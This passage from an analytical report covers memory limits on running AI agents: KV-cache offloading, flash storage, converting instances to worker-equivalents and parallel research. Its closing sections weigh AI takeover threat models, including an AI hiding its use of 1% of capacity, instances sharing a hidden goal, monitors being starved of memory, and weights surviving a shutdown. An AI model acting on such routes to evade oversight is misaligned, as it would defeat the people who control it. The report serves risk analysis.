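Most of that memory would have held sessions whose users had left. In a simulated replay of the calls, deleting each cache after an hour without use cut the peak from 502 to 141 TB. The share of calls that had to recompute their context rose only from 4.1 to 4.5%. Deleting caches after one minute without use raised that share to 14%.

Arya and colleagues also simulated HBM with room for only a tenth of the caches needed in the busiest hour. Deleting the least recently used caches forced 63% of calls to recompute their context. Moving those caches at 4-bit precision to ordinary memory twice as large as the HBM reduced that share to 5.6%, nearly all of it from sessions' first calls (5.4%). The simulation ignored transfer times and any loss of accuracy from rounding, so a real server would do somewhat worse.

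A saved cache can still go unused. When an agent's next call went to another copy of the same model in the same region, the share of its context that the server could reuse fell from 89% to 29%. Editing the context also makes the cache unusable from the point of the edit onward. In one of Shao and colleagues' tests, software that shortened agents' histories by rewriting the early parts cut the share of input found in the cache from 96.5% to between 51% and 61%.

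### When the outside storage is too small

Memory outside HBM may hardly help unless it can hold nearly all the paused agents. Shao and colleagues replayed the work of 16 coding agents at a time on eight H20 chips. The job took 212 minutes with no outside memory, 209 minutes with 5 GiB (about 5.4 GB) of ordinary memory per chip, and 128 minutes with 20 GiB per chip.

The small store failed because the server went through the other 15 agents' contexts before it came back to the first. By then their caches had pushed its cache out, and 79% of the stored blocks disappeared before anyone used them again. The space needed is roughly

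*(agents − 1) × average context × cache per token*

which came to 11.4 GiB per chip in this test, between the sizes that failed and worked.

LoomKV's experiments show how suddenly performance can drop when storage is reduced. Zhu and colleagues ran 64 live coding sessions on two H800s, with 400 GB of ordinary memory and a varying amount of solid-state storage. Cutting the combined memory and storage by 13%, from 1,200 to 1,040 GB, reduced the number of requests the server completed at an acceptable speed from 9.4 to 4.6 per minute. An acceptable speed meant a first token within two seconds and later tokens no more than 40 milliseconds apart. The share of input found in the cache fell from 84 to 55%, so the chips had to recompute much more.

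The live sessions' caches came to about 641 GB. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a server like theirs needs about 1.8 times that much storage, partly because it keeps copies of recent blocks both in ordinary memory and on disk.

### More agents in total, but not more at once

Once the storage outside HBM can hold all the paused caches, adding more of it doesn't let more agents run at once. Zhu and colleagues gave the same server 2,000 GB of solid-state storage, then raised the number of requests it would accept at once from 12 to 16. On average, only 0.8 more requests ran and 2.9 more waited, because the HBM space for caches was full. Timely answers fell from 10.6 to 3.7 per minute, although the server processed almost the same number of tokens per second.

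The chips had 108 GB of HBM for caches, enough for about 11 average sessions, so only about 11 requests ran at a time even though 64 sessions were live. Compressing the caches in HBM by about 30% raised that number to 14, but adding disks could not have raised it.

The same reasoning applies to a GB200 rack running K2.6 agents with 128,000 tokens each. Its HBM can hold about 2,900 caches, and its bandwidth and arithmetic can support roughly that many active agents at 35 tokens per second. Suppose each agent is active 20% of the time and otherwise waits. That share is below the 43% estimated for coding sessions but above the 5.6% in Microsoft's records.

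| Where the caches are | Agents that exist | Agents producing tokens at an average moment | Memory needed outside HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM only | 2,900 | 580 | None |
| HBM and 1.6 times as much ordinary memory | 7,600 | 1,500 | 21 TB |
| HBM, ordinary memory and some flash | 14,500 | 2,900 | 52 TB |
| The same with far more flash | 145,000 | 2,900 | 640 TB |

The second row uses the ratio of ordinary memory to HBM that Xia and colleagues give for a typical H100 server. From the first row to the third, the number of agents and the number working at once both rise fivefold, because waiting agents no longer take up the HBM that active ones need. After the third row, only the total number of agents grows. In the last row, each agent can run only 2% of the time and spends much of the rest in a queue. The rack never has more than 2,900 agents working at once, which is the number it could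 run without outside memory if none of them ever paused.

The transfers would be manageable. If an agent writes for 29 seconds before each pause, the 14,500 agents in the third row resume about 100 times per second in total, and the rack has to load 450 GB per second. 72 PCIe links could carry ten times that, though reading it from disk would take about 90 disks at 5 GB per second each. The server needs to write out only the tokens added since the last pause, because it already has a copy of the rest. Deleting and recomputing the caches wouldn't work at this scale, since the rack can recompute only about ten contexts per second even if it does nothing else.

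### Running with part of the cache elsewhere

An active agent can also keep part of its cache outside HBM, but with ordinary attention all of that part has to cross the link on every pass. If 40 agents on one chip each kept 4.5 GB outside HBM, a single pass would take 2.8 seconds at 64 GB per second.

Sparse attention avoids most of these transfers. FlashOffloading, the system that Wang and colleagues built for GLM-5.2, stores the full cache in ordinary memory. It keeps the index keys in HBM, along with the full entries for some 8,000 to 30,000 recently used tokens. On each pass, the chip fetches any selected tokens missing from HBM while it computes attention over the tokens it already has. It typically fetches about 300 tokens per layer, or 27 MB per agent across all layers. For a 64,000-token context, this cuts the HBM each agent needs from 6.1 GB to 1.8 GB.

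Wang and colleagues measured the effect on 32 Huawei processors in 16 groups. The arrows show the change when the server moved caches out of high-bandwidth memory during decode.

| Input tokens per agent | Agents per group | Total output, tokens per second | Time per token for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 4 → 12 | 3,787 → 6,358 | 17 → 30 ms |
| 128,000 | 2 → 6 | 1,928 → 3,692 | 17 → 26 ms |
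| 256,000 | 1 → 2 | 994 → 1,397 | 16 → 23 ms |
| 512,000 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 661 | 24 ms |

Here the number of agents producing tokens at the same moment tripled at the two shorter lengths. Total output rose less, by 68% and 91%, because each agent ran more slowly. At 64,000 tokens, 15 agents would have fit in each group, but Wang and colleagues stopped at 12 to limit the slowdown. A separate test handled a million tokens, more than the processors' HBM could hold.

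Prefill allows a similar saving even with ordinary attention, because the chip works through the model one layer at a time. FlashOffloading keeps space in HBM for only four of GLM-5.2's 78 layers of cache and copies in the next layer's data while the chip works on the current one. This raised the longest context the prefill servers could handle from about 368,000 to 1.6 million tokens.

Wang and colleagues conclude that future chips could ship with less HBM. Most of the researchers work at Huawei, which has a particular interest in such chips because US export controls limit its access to HBM. The result applies only to models with sparse attention, which now include Kimi K3.1 Pro as well as GLM-5.2.

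### High-bandwidth flash and other hardware

Chip designers could instead put a larger memory beside the processor. High-bandwidth flash stacks flash dies much as HBM stacks DRAM dies, and reads many parts of them in parallel. In *FlashAccel*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) simulated an unbuilt version of Nvidia's H200 with six such stacks added to its six HBM stacks. Each flash stack holds 192 GB and delivers 768 GB per second, so the six add 1,152 GB to the chip's 141 GB of HBM.

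In the simulation, an eight-chip server with flash produced an average of 2.5 times as many tokens as the same server with only HBM, as long as each user could wait 100 milliseconds per token. Memory capacity had grown ninefold, so reading speed was now the limit. Reading a whole flash stack takes a quarter of a second, so with ordinary attention a chip could read only about 40% of its flash in 100 milliseconds, and less at the 35 tokens per second used elsewhere in these estimates. The rest of the flash could hold the caches of paused agents. In a replay of multi-turn conversations, the larger memory held every session's cache and cut the tokens the server had to recompute by up to 89%.

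Flash takes about 4 microseconds to start delivering data, 40 times as long as HBM, so the design adds fast buffers and fetches data before the processor needs it. Without that prefetching, simulated throughput fell by 55%. The extra stacks also raised the chip's maximum power by about 31%, a serious problem for operators short of electricity.

Flash also wears out as the chip writes to it. FlashAccel estimates that each chip would write almost 150,000 TB of cache over five years and that the flash could take 1,125,000 TB. The second figure assumes that flash can take ten times as many writes because it has to hold a cache for only days rather than years. Without that gain, the flash would wear out in a little under four years.

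PAM puts small processors inside HBM, ordinary memory and solid-state disks, so that each can compute attention over the part of the cache it holds. Other chips avoid HBM by keeping everything in memory built into the processor. This memory is faster than HBM but much smaller. Cerebras's wafer-sized WSE-3 has 44 GB, so K2.6's weights alone would fill about 12 of these chips.

### The supply of other memory

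Moving paused agents out of HBM shifts some of the demand to ordinary memory, which is also in short supply. The middle estimate for the end of 2026 was 320 million instances in HBM. If the chips could run them all and agents were active 20% of the time, 1.6 billion agents could take turns, with about 1.3 billion paused at any moment. Their caches would need 6.4 EB at 5 GB each. HBM's 9% share of memory bits implies that the three big makers' output of ordinary memory is about 36 EB in 2026, so the paused caches would take up nearly a fifth of a year's production.

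Agents also need ordinary memory for the programs they run. Shao and colleagues gave each coding agent an isolated workspace with up to 8 GiB of memory, almost twice the size of a 4.5 GB cache. Unlike the cache, the workspace is in use while the agent waits for a test or build to finish, so the server can't easily move it to disk then.

Flash has much more room than ordinary memory. Li and colleagues put ordinary memory at hundreds of gigabytes to terabytes per server, and flash at terabytes to petabytes. Flash is scarce too, but it is the more realistic place to keep agents that pause for minutes or hours, because a one-second delay hardly matters after a pause that long.

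## What a limit on instances means for AI labour and AI takeover

One instance isn't equivalent to one human worker, because an agent can run all night, write faster or slower than the speed of human thought, and get the answer wrong.

### From agents to working hours

Epoch AI's estimate of 33 to 171 million frontier agents on the hardware shipped through 2027 assumes that they never stop. Li and Bye therefore convert agents into workers by comparing hours. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so each agent counts as 4.2 employees:

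*33 million × 168 / 40 = 139 million*

*171 million × 168 / 40 = 718 million*

Li and Bye round the results to 140 million and 700 million. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. By the same conversion, the 1.9 billion agents that could run on DeepSeek V4 Pro are equivalent to 8 billion full-time workers.

These figures count only hours worked, as Li and Bye point out. Data on an older model, GPT-5, allow a rough correction for speed. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At 35 tokens per second, the minimum speed used earlier for each instance, an agent writes 126,000 tokens an hour, so it would do about 8 to 76 minutes of human work in that time. Applying this to the whole range gives the equivalent of 17 million to 900 million workers. Newer models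 may need fewer tokens for the same task, and other kinds of work may need more.

It is harder to adjust the number of instances for reliability. If an agent gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and never catches its own errors, it finishes a 100-step job correctly 37% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure is 0.6%. Running many instances can make up for this when a test can identify a correct answer, such as running a program to see if it works. Otherwise someone has to check the results, and the number of checkers limits how much of the work is usable.

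More attempts also don't help with work that is beyond the model. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a machine learning technique as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, even though the agents ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. These are early results for a single technique, and agents do better at other parts of AI research, such as programming. But a million such agents would not match a million researchers at inventing new techniques.

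### Trading number for speed

An operator can run many slow instances or a few fast ones on the same chips. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) works out both extremes for 1,000 chips of a kind that might exist in 2027, each with 17.8 TB of HBM and 720 TB per second of bandwidth. The example uses a model with 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 TB at 4 bits each, and gives each instance a context of 20,000 tokens.

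| | Many slow instances | Few fast instances |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per weight set | 1 | 10 |
| Batch size | 440 | 10 |
| Instances on 1,000 chips | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Data read for each token | 16 TB | 5.3 TB |
| Tokens per second for each instance | 45 | 1,350 |
| Tokens per second in total | 20 million | 1.4 million |

Making each instance 30 times faster reduces total output by 93%. That can still be worthwhile for work in which each step depends on the one before, such as tracking down a bug, because adding instances can't make such work finish sooner.

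Memory capacity limits only the slow arrangement. In the fast arrangement, the weights and caches fill about 3% of the chips' memory, and speed depends on bandwidth and on delays between chips. A shortage of HBM capacity would hardly affect a small group of very fast instances, as long as the operator had enough chips to spread them over.

Current evidence changes both extremes. Dean's caches take 25 GB each, or 1.25 MB per token, about 36 times as much per token as Kimi K2.6's. With K2.6's caches, the slow extreme could hold over five times as many instances, each with a context of 128,000 tokens, though computing capacity might become the limit before memory did. The fast extreme is probably too optimistic. At 1,350 tokens per second, each token takes less than a millisecond, but Epoch AI found a delay of about 5 milliseconds per pass on current hardware, and even speculative decoding could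 only spread that delay over a few tokens. Dean acknowledges that the calculation doesn't fully account for communication between chips.

### Counts based on output instead of memory

Most earlier estimates of the AI workforce started from the number of tokens chips could produce. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assumed that OpenAI could run GPT-4 on the chips that had trained it. He estimated that the chips performed 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and that GPT-4 needed 10¹² operations per token. That gives 3 million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 instances at 10 tokens per second each. The 2024 forum post that estimated a million instances used the same approach, which assumes that chips do arithmetic as efficiently when running a model as when training it. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate instead assumed that chips reach only 5 to 30% of their rated speed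 when running a model.

That estimate asked how many human workers OpenAI's output was equivalent to. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, meaning hardware with as much arithmetic speed as 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI combined their likely output with a separate estimate based on ChatGPT's traffic, and arrived at 19 trillion tokens a day. It then used two exchange rates between tokens and human work:

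- People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's output matched the thinking of 80 million people.
- GPT-5 needed 0.8 to 8 million tokens for a day's worth of human software tasks, so the output matched 2.4 to 24 million people.

Combining the two gave an estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% range of 400,000 to 300 million. A third exchange rate, based on the computing power of the human brain, would give only about 100,000.

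Counting by memory gives a similar result for the same hardware. At 80 GB per H100-equivalent, the chips had about 38,000 TB of HBM. If half of that held caches of 5 GB each, there was room for 3.8 million instances, enough for 11 million eight-hour shifts a day. But the range around the 7 million estimate is so wide that the agreement is only weak evidence for either method.

Dean's forecast was part of a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, presented as their best guess. It has a leading company running about a million superintelligent instances at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, on just 6% of its computing power. Dean's more detailed table gives 600,000 instances at 430 tokens per second for the last quarter of that year. They would produce

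*600,000 × 430 × 86,400 seconds = 22 trillion tokens a day*

which is only slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025. One estimate describes this amount of output as several hundred thousand very fast researchers and the other as 7 million ordinary workers. The hardware and the models differ, but much of the gap between the headline numbers comes from what each estimate counts as one worker.

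| Estimate | Hardware | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Chips that trained GPT-4 | Instances at 10 tokens per second | 300,000 |
| Dean, for late 2027 | 6% of one company's computing power | Instances at 50 times human speed | 1 million |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | Human workdays per day | 7 million |
| Li and Bye, for 2027 | All HBM shipped from 2025 through 2027 | Agents running continuously | 33–171 million |

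Speed is also why Dean's instances need so much hardware. The chips set aside for them would hold about 178,000 TB of HBM, or 300 GB for each of the 600,000 instances. That is slightly above the 56 to 290 GB implied by Li and Bye's estimate for frontier agents, and far above the 10 GB in the middle case of the yearly table.

Dean warns that the forecast of how the company uses its chips depends on the scenario's rapid progress. That progress includes the best model shrinking from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming far more capable. Kokotajlo and colleagues later clarified that, when they published, 2027 was their single most likely year for such AI and their median dates were somewhat later. The forecast of total hardware may be too low, because Dean expected the world's AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year, while Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity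 is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

### How far divided work can speed up research

Many forecasts of an intelligence explosion rely on a feedback loop in which AI researchers find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more AI researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard models of this loop leave out a limit. They assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. But two teams that make the same discovery contribute no more than one, so extra researchers help only if they can do different useful work at the same time.

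Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more engineers work in parallel, but at any given moment the existing tools limit how many can contribute.

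AI research has similar constraints. Each stage of a training run can't start until the previous one finishes, so more chips allow more experiments but don't make each one shorter. If a tenth of a year-long project has to be done in order, the project will take at least about five weeks, however many instances work on it. Faster instances could shorten the time spent thinking, but not the wait for experiments.

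Instances also have to avoid repeating each other's work. They should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share code and records instantly. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But instances of the same model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

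The feedback loop depends on how quickly the tools for dividing work improve. If they improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard prediction of an explosion holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology improves, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If they can only sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and a fixed time to work on it, to find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work.

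Dean's forecast already includes one limit of this kind. In late 2027, the company spends 6% of its computing power on running AI researchers and 35% on their experiments. Dean keeps the first share low because the company has plenty of researchers but too little computing power for experiments. The company could run several times as many instances but has no good use for them, so memory doesn't limit the research.

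### Why scarce memory might make a takeover harder

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of society against people's wishes. Some arguments for taking this risk seriously depend on a large number of AI copies running at once. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, argued that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the computing power that created it to run several hundred million copies for about a year. He thought that many copies could defeat humanity even if none was smarter than a person.

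The memory estimates suggest that an AI acting on its own behalf could not spread to millions of home computers and run well on each of them. It would need HBM to run at a useful speed. A 2026 frontier model, at 2.4 TB in the middle estimate, needs 13 of the chips in a GB200 rack just to hold its weights.

The chips are also concentrated in known places. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that one Amazon campus in Indiana held about 500,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic at the end of 2025, and two xAI data centres in Memphis held about 550,000. The three sites together had nearly 7% of the world's working total. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A few governments and companies could therefore cut off most of the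 hardware that a rogue AI would need.

Most of this hardware is also used for other work. Demand for tokens has been growing faster than supply, so an AI that took over a large part of a data centre would slow down service for paying customers, who would complain. Karnofsky's argument involves several hundred million instances, which is more than the total number of frontier agents that Li and Bye expect the hardware of 2027 to support.

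### Replies to the argument

A takeover might need far fewer instances than that. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. The same share of Li and Bye's agents would be 3 to 26 million. An AI that secretly controlled 1% of those would have 33,000 to 260,000 instances, compared with the roughly 10,000 people the leading AI companies together employed in 2025. A company could easily mistake a 1% loss of capacity for an ordinary fault or a busy day.

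A single company's share could also grow. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's computing power. If their combined computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples, they would have about 80% within five years.

Paid use may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because an AI could misuse the work it was already doing instead of stealing capacity. A company's instances share the same weights, so if training gave one of them a hidden goal, the others probably have it too. Many already have access to customers' code and computers. In the AI 2027 forecast, the instances that matter most do AI research inside the company and don't serve customers. The company could monitor them with other AI systems, but those also need memory, so a shortage could weaken oversight too. Dean allocates 4% of the company's computing power to monitoring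 in late 2027.

Customers may also not use all the capacity. Li and Bye calculate that selling just 20% of the computing power at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, whereas the leading developers would earn about $1 trillion if their revenue keeps growing fivefold a year. Lower prices could attract enough use to make up the difference, but otherwise many chips would be idle.

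Knowing where the data centres are helps only if someone is willing to switch them off. Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year, or about $40 million a day, for one of the Memphis sites and part of the other. Anthropic's managers would want strong evidence before shutting them down. Switching off the chips would also leave the weights and any saved sessions on disk, where they could be loaded onto other hardware and run again.

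For some kinds of work, faster instances can make up for having fewer of them. Dean's fast arrangement would run 1,000 instances at about 160 times human thinking speed, if humans think at 380 words a minute. Based on the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks, each instance would do only 5 to 49 hours of human work per hour, and current hardware can't run them that fast. Even so, a few thousand instances that each did the work of ten people could plan or break into computers much faster than defenders could respond. They would still have to wait for anything that takes time in the physical world, such as building a factory.

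Better software weakens the argument most over time. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Memory needs fall more slowly, since prices also reflect cheaper hardware and profit margins. At the 56 to 290 GB per agent implied by Li and Bye's estimate, a million frontier agents need 2,700 to 14,000 GB300 racks. If the memory needed for an agent of fixed ability falls threefold a year, a million agents of the same ability would need 100 to 520 racks three years later, few enough for a single large building. The best models would be more capable by then, and defenders could run many more agents too, but a memory limit that prevents a dangerous number of instances in one year may not do so a few years later.
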